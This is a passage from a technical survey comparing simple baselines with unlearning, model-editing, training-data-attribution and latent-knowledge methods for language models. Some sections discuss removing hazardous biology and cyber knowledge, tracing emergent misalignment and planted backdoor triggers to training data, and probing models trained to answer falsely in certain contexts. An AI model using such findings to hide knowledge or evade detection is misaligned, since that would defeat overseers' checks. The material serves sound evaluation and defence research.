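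On TOFU, a similar instruction had no effect, but filtering the model's answers worked well. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, a filter based on GPT-4 blocked 92.2% of the answers about them and let through correct answers to 99.5% of the other questions. Searching for the authors' names did about as well, with rates of 92% and 100%, because nearly every question names exactly one author. A good score on a benchmark that a name search can nearly solve is weak evidence for a more complex method.

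WMDP was a harder test. Thaker and colleagues had Llama 2 7B judge whether each question would suit an ordinary college exam. If it would not, they told the model under test to answer incorrectly. They compared this filter with RMU, which fine-tunes a few layers to move their activations on hazardous text towards a random vector while keeping their activations on other text close to their original values. The table gives accuracy in percent.

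| Method | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | College biology | Virology | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 63.7 | 44.0 | 68.1 | 52.4 | 58.1 |
| Prompt | 48.7 | 39.8 | 54.9 | 41.6 | 46.1 |
| Filter | 47.5 | 37.4 | 66.7 | 48.2 | 56.6 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 63.2 | 25.9 | 57.1 |

Thaker and colleagues concluded that prompts and filters can achieve results comparable to fine-tuning. On hazardous biology questions, however, RMU removed 84% of the model's accuracy above chance, while the filter removed only 42%. But RMU also reduced accuracy on ordinary virology questions almost to chance, while the filter reduced it by only four points.

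### Comparing methods at equal retained ability

A method can always forget more by damaging the model more. A model with random weights has forgotten everything, but it is useless. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, therefore match how much each model retains before they compare how much it has forgotten. They mix the weights θ from before and after unlearning,

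θ_mix = (1 − α) θ_before + α θ_after,

and look for the largest α that preserves at least 95% of the original score on retained data (90% for the larger of their two models). They score both kinds of data by extraction strength,

ES = 1 − k/n,

where n is the number of tokens in the correct answer and k is how many of them the model has to see before it completes the rest correctly. If it needs the first four tokens of a ten-token answer, ES is 0.6.

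Matching can reverse a ranking, as it did in the results for Phi-1.5, a small language model that had to forget 1% of the TOFU authors. A good method scores high on retained data and low on targeted data.

| Model | Retained data, unmatched | Targeted data, unmatched | Retained data, matched | Targeted data, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.443 | 0.597 | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.426 | 0.375 |
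| NPO | 0.207 | 0.065 | 0.442 | 0.126 |

Without matching, gradient ascent seems to remove more of the targeted knowledge than NPO, but it also wipes out the knowledge the model was meant to retain. After mixing restores that knowledge, the gradient-ascent model has three times as much of the targeted knowledge as the NPO model.

The two methods tend to fail in opposite ways. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by making the targeted answers ever less likely, with no point at which it stops. NPO (negative preference optimization) multiplies each step by a weight,

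w = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β),

where p is the answer's current probability, p₀ is its original probability, and β is a setting. The weight starts at 1 and approaches 0 as the answer becomes unlikely. In one run, Wang and colleagues found that it was close to 0 soon after the first pass through the data. This protects the rest of the model but can leave the unlearning incomplete.

Matching doesn't always favour NPO. Wang and colleagues tested two models with three amounts of data to forget, and gradient ascent left less targeted knowledge than NPO in three of the six cases, but in only one when they reworded the questions. They suggest that gradient ascent sometimes overfits to the exact wording. The matching was also imperfect, because in one of the three cases where gradient ascent did better, it had preserved only 86% of the original retained score, below the 95% target.

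Mixing weights cannot adjust a prompt or a filter, because neither changes the model's weights. Researchers could instead vary how readily a filter refuses. They can also compare methods at several levels of retention, as *GRU* (2025) does at 85%, 90% and 95%, to check that the ranking does not depend on one threshold.

### Tuning the simple objectives

An easy way to limit the damage from gradient ascent is to keep training on data that the model should retain. The resulting method, called gradient difference, minimizes

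L = −L_forget + λ L_retain,

where L_forget and L_retain are the model's prediction losses on the two kinds of data and λ sets the balance. A variant replaces L_retain with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. Researchers had often dismissed such methods as ineffective. Wang and colleagues tried eight values of λ from 1 to 100, and after matching retention, one of the two methods left the least targeted knowledge in Llama 2 7B for all three amounts of data. On Phi-1.5, neither ever came first on the original wording.

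*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on a TOFU task with a small Llama model. It reports 27 tuning trials per method, but the settings it lists for gradient difference amount to only 20. It scored each method on forgetting, general utility and privacy. The privacy score measures how closely the model's results match those of a retrained model on tests that try to detect training data. The table gives the scores for two methods and the retrained model.

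| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Harmonic mean of all three | Harmonic mean without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, ranks first of the eight methods when all three scores are combined, and gradient difference ranks last. Without the privacy score, gradient difference ranks first and SimNPO sixth.

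The second ranking is flawed because it rewards methods for forgetting more than a model that never learned the data. The retrained model never saw the authors, yet its forgetting score is only 0.31, presumably because it can guess parts of some answers. Its harmonic mean without privacy is 0.47 (the paper repeats 0.58 here, which seems to be an error), so six of the eight methods score higher than the model they are meant to imitate.

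The first ranking is not entirely fair to gradient difference either. Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings based only on forgetting and utility, because a developer who needs unlearning would not have a retrained model to compare with. This tuning favored excessive forgetting, which the privacy score then penalized. Gradient difference might have ranked higher with gentler settings, so its last place is weak evidence of how well it could do.

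*UnlearningSoup* (2026) describes sensitivity to settings as a common limitation of unlearning methods. The data each method receives also matters. *CALIBURN* (2026) proposes a method that needs no retained data, so its comparison includes a version of RMU trained only on the data to forget.

### Unlearning with sparse autoencoders

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to make a model forget hazardous biology by changing SAE latents. They discarded latents that were often active on ordinary text and selected those most active on text about biological weapons. Whenever a selected latent was active, they set it to a fixed negative value. In a case study of one latent, setting it to zero instead made no noticeable difference.

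Researchers compared an SAE-based unlearning method with RMU on Gemma 2 2B. They used only WMDP questions that the original model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, which excluded most lucky guesses. The two methods could reach similar levels of forgetting. The SAE method reduced accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions more than RMU did, but it increased prediction loss on ordinary web text less. The ranking at equal forgetting therefore depends on which retained ability researchers measure.

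Farrell and colleagues deliberately chose multiple-choice questions on subjects unrelated to biology: history, geography, computer science and human ageing. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the SAE method spares harmless biology better than RMU, which removed nearly all of the model's virology knowledge in Thaker and colleagues' results.

To test whether the latents' directions mattered, Farrell and colleagues set a randomly chosen latent, instead of the selected one, to a negative value whenever the selected latent became active. On Gemma 2 2B, this produced much less forgetting and a higher loss on web text. On the older Gemma 2B, the random latents worked as well as the selected ones. In that model, the SAE may have only detected the topic, and any large disturbance may then have spoiled the answer. A probe that detects hazardous biology and triggers a refusal would be a useful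 baseline, because it would do the same thing more simply.

Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAEs or the method of intervening on them would have to improve greatly to compete with fine-tuning. Later papers have pursued unlearning with SAEs, including *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026).

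### Hiding knowledge or removing it

The main objection to prompts and filters as baselines is that they leave the knowledge in the weights. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the filter. The SAE method has the same limitation, as Farrell and colleagues acknowledge.

Thaker and colleagues make a claim only about behaviour. They assume that users can reach the model only through its developer's service and ask ordinary questions without trying to get around the filter. A filter is a fair baseline for any method that claims to control answers under these conditions. It may become slower and less accurate as the list of forbidden topics grows, so researchers should also test it on long lists. *ICCU* (2026) uses a filter and a classifier from Thaker and colleagues as baselines in a setting where deletion requests accumulate.

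A filter is not a fair baseline for a method that claims to remove knowledge, because it is not designed to remove it. Dorna and colleagues define unlearning as eliminating the target data's influence on the model, and Wang and colleagues want to measure what knowledge remains in the weights. But changing the weights does not prove that knowledge has been removed, since researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge from fine-tuned models, including models treated with RMU.

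A model retrained without the forgotten data helps to test whether unlearning removed the knowledge. Dorna and colleagues trained unlearned models on the forgotten data again and compared them with models that had never seen it. If an unlearned model relearns the data faster than a retrained model learns it, some of the knowledge probably survived unlearning.

Researchers also have to check that their measure can detect knowledge. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models with the targeted facts and 30 without them, then tested how well various measures distinguished the two groups. Extraction strength had an AUROC of 0.92. ROUGE, which measures how much of the correct answer's wording a model reproduces, had an AUROC of 0.79, partly because a model can match the wording of an answer without knowing the fact in it.

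### Fine-tuning as a baseline for editing

ROME, a specialized editor, changes one weight matrix in one layer. It first finds a layer that strongly influences whether the model recalls the fact, then replaces the layer's matrix W with W + uvᵀ. For an input x, the layer now outputs

Wx + u(v · x).

ROME chooses v so that v · x is large when the model processes the subject of the fact, such as "TextEdit", and small for most other inputs. It chooses u to push the model towards the new answer. It needs to be given the words that name the subject, along with statistics from Wikipedia text. A successor, MEMIT, spreads many edits over several layers.

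In *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, Gangadhar and Stratos (2024) argue that plain fine-tuning looked weak because researchers had done it badly. They made 10,000 edits to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and improved the training in three steps. They scored the results by the harmonic mean of success on the edited prompts, success on paraphrases and accuracy on facts that should not change.

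| Method | ZsRE | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on whole sentences | 44.8 | 52.8 |
| Training only on the answers | 58.3 | 54.3 |
| Adding paraphrases | 56.1 | 63.7 |
| Adding random facts that should stay the same | 62.0 | 86.5 |
| MEMIT | 50.8 | 85.8 |

The improved fine-tuning baseline beats MEMIT on both datasets, but its large lead on ZsRE is misleading. Before any edits, GPT-J answered 27.0% of the unrelated ZsRE questions correctly. An editor that made every edit perfectly and changed nothing else would therefore score 3 / (1/100 + 1/100 + 1/27) = 52.6. MEMIT came close to this score. Fine-tuning reached 62.0 because it also raised accuracy on the unrelated questions to 35.6%, probably by teaching the model what the dataset's answers usually look like.

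On CounterFact, fine-tuning had a small lead over MEMIT but made the model's text more repetitive. The fluency score, which is low for repetitive text, fell from 622 to 352, while MEMIT kept it at 620. When Gangadhar and Stratos added Wikipedia text to the training, fluency recovered to 609, but the editing score fell to 84.8, just below MEMIT's. Fine-tuning can thus roughly match MEMIT on this dataset while keeping the model almost as fluent.

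ROME still outperformed fine-tuning for single edits on CounterFact, scoring 89.2 against 83.1 on GPT-2 XL. With 10,000 edits on GPT-J, it scored only 50.3. ROME was designed for single edits, so outperforming it on thousands at once is weak evidence that a new editor works well.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, found another fault in the usual baseline. Researchers had trained on one edit until the model learned it, then moved on to the next and never returned. After 1,000 edits, Llama 3 8B kept only 51% of the first fifth but 96% of the last fifth, because later edits overwrote earlier ones. Yang and colleagues instead went through all the edits repeatedly, as ordinary fine-tuning does. This raised overall success from 75.3% to 99.7% for one fine-tuning method and from 3.8% to 90.5% for another. Two other methods still failed on nearly every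 edit, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the methods' design.

Training on groups of edits instead of one at a time reduced the damage to the model's general abilities. Yang and colleagues also searched for the best part of each model to train. They report that the resulting method outperformed the best specialized editors by an average of 33.72% in editing success.

Repeated passes require all the edits to be available. If edits arrive one at a time, Yang and colleagues propose storing them and fine-tuning again on the whole collection. This is often practical, but it makes the task easier than updating a model once per edit without keeping earlier edits. A fair comparison would let the specialized editing methods use the stored edits too.

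### More realistic tests of edits

Standard editing tests can be easy to pass. On CounterFact, an edit counts as successful if the new answer becomes more likely than the old one, even if the model would output neither. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared standard scores with scores from a more realistic evaluation, applying each edit separately to the original Llama 2 7B chat model. The table gives the share of edits that succeeded.

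| Method | ZsRE, standard | ZsRE, realistic | QAEdit, standard | QAEdit, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.000 | 0.562 | 1.000 | 0.611 |
| ROME | 0.964 | 0.741 | 0.955 | 0.585 |
| MEMIT | 0.950 | 0.685 | 0.929 | 0.552 |

Fine-tuning comes first in the standard tests on both ZsRE and QAEdit. Under realistic conditions, it falls behind ROME and MEMIT on ZsRE but stays slightly ahead of them on QAEdit. A baseline or new editor that comes first in a standard test may therefore fall behind other methods in actual use.

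An edit should also change whatever follows from the new fact. If a model learns that a country has a new president, it should give a new answer when asked who the president's spouse is. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) tested such consequences and found that prominent editing methods often failed to produce them. A simple baseline that put the new fact in the prompt performed best.

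This baseline is a fair comparison because editing papers mostly claim to change a model's answers, not to erase the old fact. It is less practical for large numbers of edits. Gangadhar and Stratos left a similar method out of their comparison because it needs a strong model and handles only one edit at a time. With 10,000 edits, a system would first have to find the facts relevant to each question, and its mistakes would lower the baseline's score.

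## Comparing training data attribution with text search

*Training data attribution* looks for the training examples responsible for a model's output. Researchers hope to use it to trace a false answer to a bad source, or harmful behaviour to the examples that caused it. As with tools that read activations, the simplest baseline uses only text. A search engine can look for training examples that resemble the output without using the model.

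### What an influence function computes

The standard method, the *influence function*, estimates how the model's loss on an output q (a measure of how badly it predicts q) would change if a training example z counted slightly more in training:

I(z, q) = −∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The gradient ∇L(z) lists how the loss on the training example z changes with each of the model's weights. The Hessian, H, describes the curvature of the training loss with respect to the weights. Multiplying −∇L(z) by the inverse of H gives the shift in the weights that would result from giving z more importance, and multiplying that shift by ∇L(q) gives its effect on the loss of the output q. A negative result means the example made the output more likely, although many papers reverse the sign.

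The Hessian H has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 580 million weights, that is about 3.4 × 10¹⁷ entries, which makes the matrix far too large to store or invert. Researchers therefore approximate H or leave it out. TracIn leaves it out and sums ∇L(q) · ∇L(z) over several checkpoints saved during training. Dividing each gradient by its length often helps, because otherwise a few examples with large gradients rank high for every query. Even these methods have to compute a gradient for every training example.

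### Three cheap rivals

BM25, a classic search formula, scores a document D by the words it shares with a query. Lù (2024), in *BM25S*, gives a common version:

score = Σ ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)) × f / (f + k₁(1 − b + b|D|/avg)).

The sum runs over the query's words. N is the number of documents, n is how many contain the word, f is how often the word occurs in D, and |D|/avg is the document's length relative to the average. The logarithm gives rare words more weight. The setting k₁ (often 1.5) limits the benefit of repeating a word, and b (often 0.75) penalizes long documents.

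Suppose someone searches 1,000 passages of equal length for "Cadillac founded". If 4 passages contain "Cadillac" and 99 contain "founded", the words have weights of 5.40 and 2.31. A passage that contains each word once scores (5.40 + 2.31) × 1/2.5, or about 3.1. A passage that contains "founded" three times but not "Cadillac" scores 2.31 × 3/4.5, or about 1.5. A passage about how Henry Leland started the luxury carmaker scores 0, because it shares no words with the query.

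A text-embedding model could find that last passage, because texts with similar meanings usually get vectors with a high cosine similarity. The third baseline also uses cosine similarity, but it compares activations of the model under study, often called hidden states. It needs access to the model but no gradients, so it can be used to test whether computing gradients is worthwhile.

### Finding the fact or changing the prediction

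In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a 580-million-parameter model on Wikipedia sentences with a name blanked out, then tested attribution on facts the model had learned during fine-tuning. Their main score was mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first sentence that states the fact.

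BM25 scored 77.6%, against 64.3% for hidden states, 62.4% for TracIn and 67.7% for those two methods combined. BM25 did better even though the researchers tuned only the attribution methods and had them rank a shortlist that always included the right sentences, while BM25 searched everything. TracIn scored 62.4% with gradients from the model's original pretraining but 48.6% with gradients from the fine-tuning that taught it the facts, which suggests that it partly detected similar texts instead of tracing what the model had learned.

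Shared words explain part of BM25's lead. In a second test, Akyürek and colleagues invented facts about entities with interchangeable names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", and paraphrased the statements about them. TracIn scored 100% and BM25 scored 87.7%, though TracIn again had the easier shortlist.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, added a test of influence. They applied their gradient method, TrackStar, to an 8-billion-parameter model. To measure a retrieved passage's influence, they trained the finished model on it for one extra step and recorded the change in the probability of the answer. They averaged this change over each method's top ten passages.

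| Method | Stated fact, Wikipedia (MRR) | Change in probability, Wikipedia | Stated fact, web (MRR) | Change in probability, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Text embeddings | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |
| Sentences labelled as stating the fact | – | +0.52% | – | – |

Text search was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages changed the model's prediction more, even more than sentences known to state the fact. A model can guess an answer from indirect evidence. For example, TrackStar's top passage for the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, Addis Ababa, was about a different man called Alemayehu, and the shared name may have helped the model guess the city. But some of TrackStar's choices were wrong, such as an advertisement for a podcast about games and comics,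 which was its top passage for the city where Cadillac was formed.

The influence test also favours gradient methods, because one training step moves the weights roughly along the passage's gradient, and TrackStar ranks passages by comparing that gradient with the answer's. The test measures what more training on a passage would do, not whether the model would have answered differently if it had never seen it. In the Wikipedia experiment, the candidate sentences came from a separate collection, not from the model's training set.

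Testing a method on a shortlist of candidates can hide its failure on the full set. Chang and colleagues found that TRAK, an earlier gradient method, had an MRR of 0.401 with 300 wrong candidates per query, but only 0.001 with all 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences as candidates.

### Matching the test to the claim

If a thousand passages in the training data state a fact, a search engine may find them all, yet removing just one would hardly affect the model. Finding passages that state a fact and finding passages that affected the model are therefore different tasks that need different tests.

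| Claim | Test | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| These examples state the fact | Labels, or a model that checks whether each passage supports the fact | BM25 and text embeddings |
| More training on these examples would make the output likelier | One extra training step | The same, and examples known to state the fact |
| The output depends on these examples | Remove them and retrain | Removing as many examples chosen by text search, and as many at random |
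| These examples are harmful | Labels | A language model that reads each example |

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran both retrieval and retraining tests. They first adapted the Wikipedia benchmark of Akyürek and colleagues, then built one with less shared wording. For the new benchmark, they consistently replaced some answers in the training data, such as "Italy" with "Canada", and looked for new questions that the fine-tuned model answered with the same false name. An altered statement about where a cheese originated could then be a source of a false answer about where someone died, although the two share little except "Canada". The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. Recall is the share of correct examples that appear in a method's top 50, and the last column shows how often the model still gave the false answer after retraining without the top ten examples for each altered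 name.

| Method | Recall, old benchmark | Recall, new benchmark | False answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.866 | 0.313 | 27.3% |
| Hidden states | 0.370 | 0.625 | 20.2% |
| Cosine of gradients | 0.257 | 0.626 | 1.0% |
| LESS | 0.036 | 0.491 | 23.0% |
| Product of gradients | 0.013 | 0.226 | 32.5% |

LESS also compares the directions of gradients, after adjusting them for how the training algorithm uses them. Jiao and colleagues conclude that attribution consistently outperforms the baselines on the new benchmark. For this model, however, the unscaled product of gradients did worse than BM25, and hidden states matched the best gradient method on recall. Only retraining showed a difference between those two methods, with false-answer rates of 20.2% and 1.0%. On the smallest model, the rates were nearly equal, at 13.3% and 12.7%.

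The retraining experiments lack a control that removes a random set of training examples of the same size. Jiao and colleagues tested only questions that the original model had answered falsely in all five attempts. A retrained model would probably answer some of these differently even if the removed examples were irrelevant, so part of the drop to 27.3% after BM25's removals may not be due to which examples BM25 selected. Another useful baseline would be a language model that checks whether each training example is true, since the altered statements are obviously false.

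### Tracing harmful behaviour

For finding harmful training data, the strongest text-only baseline is usually a language model trained to recognize unsafe content. Jiao and colleagues mixed 66 to 97 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and gave the attribution methods a few similar unsafe examples as queries. In a harder version, they added conversations in which the assistant refused a harmful request. They scored each ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 for a perfect ranking and below 0.01 for a random ranking of this data.

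| Method | Without added refusals | With added refusals |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| Hidden states, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| LESS, Pythia 1B | 0.704 | 0.515 |

Hidden states did best when the data contained no refusals. With refusals present, hidden states and LESS often ranked safe answers to harmful requests as unsafe, while the classifiers' performance hardly changed. Other methods for cleaning a dataset should therefore be compared with a classifier.

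These queries were unsafe examples written in advance, not the model's own answers. When Jiao and colleagues used unsafe answers from Pythia 1B as queries, LESS's AUPRC fell from 0.724 to 0.006 on one dataset and from 1.000 to 0.002 on another, no better than guessing. LESS's earlier scores show that it can find examples similar to a given one, which is easier than tracing a model's own answer back to its training data.

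LESS did better in the retraining test. Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 examples that each of four methods ranked as most unsafe, without added refusals, and measured how often the retrained model gave a fully harmful answer. LESS led to the lowest rate in all nine combinations of model and dataset, ahead of WildGuard and hidden states. Such a consistent result is unlikely to be luck, but the individual rates are noisy. In one case, removing 30 of 97 unsafe examples with LESS left a rate of 22.7%, which was lower than the 32.0% for a model trained without any of the 97.

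Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, applied attribution to emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half harmless and half flawed, with flaws such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Their method replaces the output in the influence function with a direction v in the activations that represents a trait, such as "evil". They also derived a much cheaper approximation,

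score = v · a(x, y) − v · a(x, y′),

where a(x, y) is the activation on a training prompt x with its training answer y, and y′ is the answer that the model would have given anyway. The cheapest version drops the second term.

Kowal and colleagues ranked the training examples, removed those with the highest scores, retrained the model and had a language model judge how evil its answers were. Their full method worked best on all four datasets, while the faster versions matched ordinary influence functions in many settings. The fastest version, which amounts to running a linear probe over the training data, scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for the full method. Because the flaws are visible in the text, a language model rating how bad each example is would be a strong baseline. It would have to rate severity because Kowal and colleagues found that some flawed examples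 caused more misalignment than others.

Results also depend on how researchers define the behaviour they trace. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) planted wrong answers in a training set and compared attribution with random selection, gradient size and similarity of representations. Attribution found the wrong answers with an AUPRC of 0.64 to 0.94 when it measured influence on the model's answer, but only 0.11 to 0.13 when it measured influence on the explanation. Researchers should therefore settle this definition before comparing their method with a baseline. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever attribution method supports their claim.

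Many of these tests use planted examples because nobody knows the true sources of behaviour in ordinary training data. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) uses planted examples of harmful data, false knowledge and backdoors, which make a model misbehave when a trigger appears. If the trigger is a fixed phrase, searching for it may find every planted example, so BM25 is an essential baseline for such tests.

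### Checking for shared wording

Researchers can test how much any of these methods depends on shared words by rewriting the query:

1. Paraphrase the query or translate it into another language, replacing names where possible, and leave the training data unchanged.
2. Check that the model still gives the same answer. If it doesn't, the new query concerns a different behaviour.
3. Run every method again on the original and rewritten queries, with the same candidates.
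4. Include a text-embedding model that handles paraphrases and both languages, because BM25 is bound to do badly when few words match.

*FASTTRACK* (2024) reports that paraphrasing greatly reduced BM25's precision and recall. It also found that TracIn, a gradient method, missed training examples that stated the right fact when their questions were constructed differently, so gradient methods can also depend on the form of the text.

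Suppose translation lowers BM25's MRR from 0.80 to 0.30, an influence method's from 0.78 to 0.72, and a multilingual embedding model's from 0.75 to 0.70. The influence method is then far ahead of BM25's word matching but only 0.02 ahead of the embedding model, so its access to the model being studied adds little to its ability to find the right passages. Only retraining could show whether it is better than the embedding model at finding the examples that shaped the answer.

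## Setting a ceiling with supervised references

Planted training examples give attribution researchers known answers to check against. Some other methods, such as those meant to reveal what a model knows about questions that people can't answer, have to work without correct labels. To test such a method, researchers use questions that people can answer and hide the answers from the method. They also train a supervised reference on those answers and use its score as the skyline.

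### How much of the gap a method recovers

Suppose that a method without labels answers 72% of yes-no questions correctly. This is a poor result if a simple prompt gets 71%, and an excellent one if a probe trained on true labels gets only 73%. The method therefore needs both a floor and a ceiling. To place it between them, researchers can write its score as the floor plus a share *s* of the gap,

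method = floor + s × (ceiling − floor),

and solve for the share:

s = (method − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

This share is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which has the same form as Garg's normalized score. With a floor of 60 and a ceiling of 80, a method that scores 72 has a PGR of 12/20, or 0.6. If researchers stop training the supervised reference too early and it reaches only 75, the PGR rises to 12/15, or 0.8, although the method is no better. The PGR is also unstable when the gap between floor and ceiling is small. With a floor of 78 and a ceiling of 80, a chance difference of one point in the method's score changes the PGR by 0.5.

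### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to answer yes-no questions from a model's activations without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), writes each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". It subtracts the average "Yes" activations from the first version and the average "No" activations from the second, so that a probe can't simply detect the last word. A linear probe then turns the activations into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that each version is true. Training minimizes the average of

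L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term penalizes a probe that outputs 0.5 every time. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

The floor in the table below is the model's accuracy when asked directly, with its answers balanced so that half go each way ("calibrated zero-shot"). The ceiling is the accuracy of a logistic regression trained on true labels. The accuracies are averages over ten datasets, and the PGR is calculated from these averages.

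| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Supervised | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 | −0.14 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 | 0.22 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 | 0.26 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 | 0.49 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 | 0.18 |
| Mean | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 | 0.24 |

CCS beats direct questions by four points on average and recovers about a quarter of the gap to the supervised ceiling. The PGR would be 0.63 if the gap were measured from chance accuracy (50%). A sixth model, T0, has no PGR because its zero-shot accuracy and ceiling are both 90.5%. Burns, Ye and colleagues left T0 out of their averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

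Another experiment tested CCS with a prefix of wrongly answered questions, meant to make the models' answers unreliable. The prefix lowered UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS scored 83.8%. This supports the claim that CCS can find answers the model doesn't give, but only for UnifiedQA, because the prefix had little effect on most of the other models.

### Random probes and distracting features

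The CCS loss is the same for a probe that gets every answer right and one that gets every answer wrong. Burns, Ye and colleagues therefore scored each probe both ways on the test set and reported the higher accuracy, which makes 50% too low a floor. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, measured the accuracy of untrained CCS probes, with random weights. On some easy datasets, these probes averaged 75%, which reduces the lead of CCS but does not eliminate it. Collin Burns replied that going from 75% to 95% would still remove four fifths of the errors, and that he expected random probes to do worse on most models and datasets.

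Roger also trained CCS repeatedly, each time requiring the new probe's direction to be perpendicular to all earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, it went from 92% to 91% after the first direction was excluded. A high score therefore doesn't show that CCS has found *the* direction for what the model believes.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't single out knowledge. Take any property *h* that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question contains the word "banana". A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a loss of

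[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0,

the lowest possible. The proof shows that such a probe can exist, not that training will find it, so they tested this on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews. The accuracy of CCS at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, and many of its probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy. Two simpler methods that ignore the consistency of yes and no, clustering (k-means) and the main dimension of variation (PCA), also found the word instead of the sentiment.

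When the prompt reported the opinion of someone called Alice, the unsupervised methods similarly predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note, however, that the probes may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched. Logistic regression trained on the true labels worked well in all their experiments, so the activations still contained the sentiment and the unsupervised methods had picked a more prominent feature. Without this ceiling, readers might have concluded that the added words stopped the model from representing the review's sentiment.

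PCA also did nearly as well as CCS under ordinary conditions, with 97 to 98% of its effectiveness in the original experiments, according to an analysis that Farquhar and colleagues cite. If this percentage applies to CCS's mean accuracy of 71.2%, CCS's loss added about two points, and most of the result came from the paired activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a different normalization to deal with distracting features.

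### Building a reference from known answers

Alice's opinion was easy to separate from the truth because the researchers had written it into the prompt. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained models to make errors whenever "Bob" appears in the prompt, so each question has both a true answer and a "Bob" answer.

Two supervised probes can serve as references for such a model. One is trained on true labels in prompts with Bob and shows how much of the truth a probe can recover there. The other is trained only on prompts without Bob, where the model answers honestly, and shows how well a probe transfers from those prompts to prompts with Bob. If an unsupervised method falls short of the first probe but matches the second, it may be limited by the change of context rather than by its lack of labels.

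Supervised references can also test SAEs. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* built *supervised dictionaries* for this purpose. In a simple version, researchers label each text with the attributes that matter for a task, such as which name comes first. The direction for each value of an attribute is the average activation on texts with that value minus the overall average x̄. The dictionary then reconstructs an activation as

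x̂ = x̄ + Σⱼ vⱼ,

where vⱼ is the direction for the text's value of attribute *j*.

Researchers can run the same tests on this dictionary and an SAE, such as replacing the direction for "Mary" with the one for "John" and checking that the model's answer changes to match. If the supervised dictionary also fails, the test may require something that no sum of directions can do, and the SAE's failure is weak evidence against the SAE. The dictionary is a ceiling only for the labelled attributes. An SAE could reconstruct the activations more accurately by capturing everything else in the text, yet still be worse at changing the name.

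### Weak-to-strong training

Supervised references also define the scale for research on *weak-to-strong training*, in which a weak model supervises a stronger one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used this to imitate a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves. The experiment has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on true labels. Its test score is the floor, and its predictions on new examples become the weak labels.
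2. Fine-tune a large model, the student, on the weak labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels. Its test score is the ceiling.

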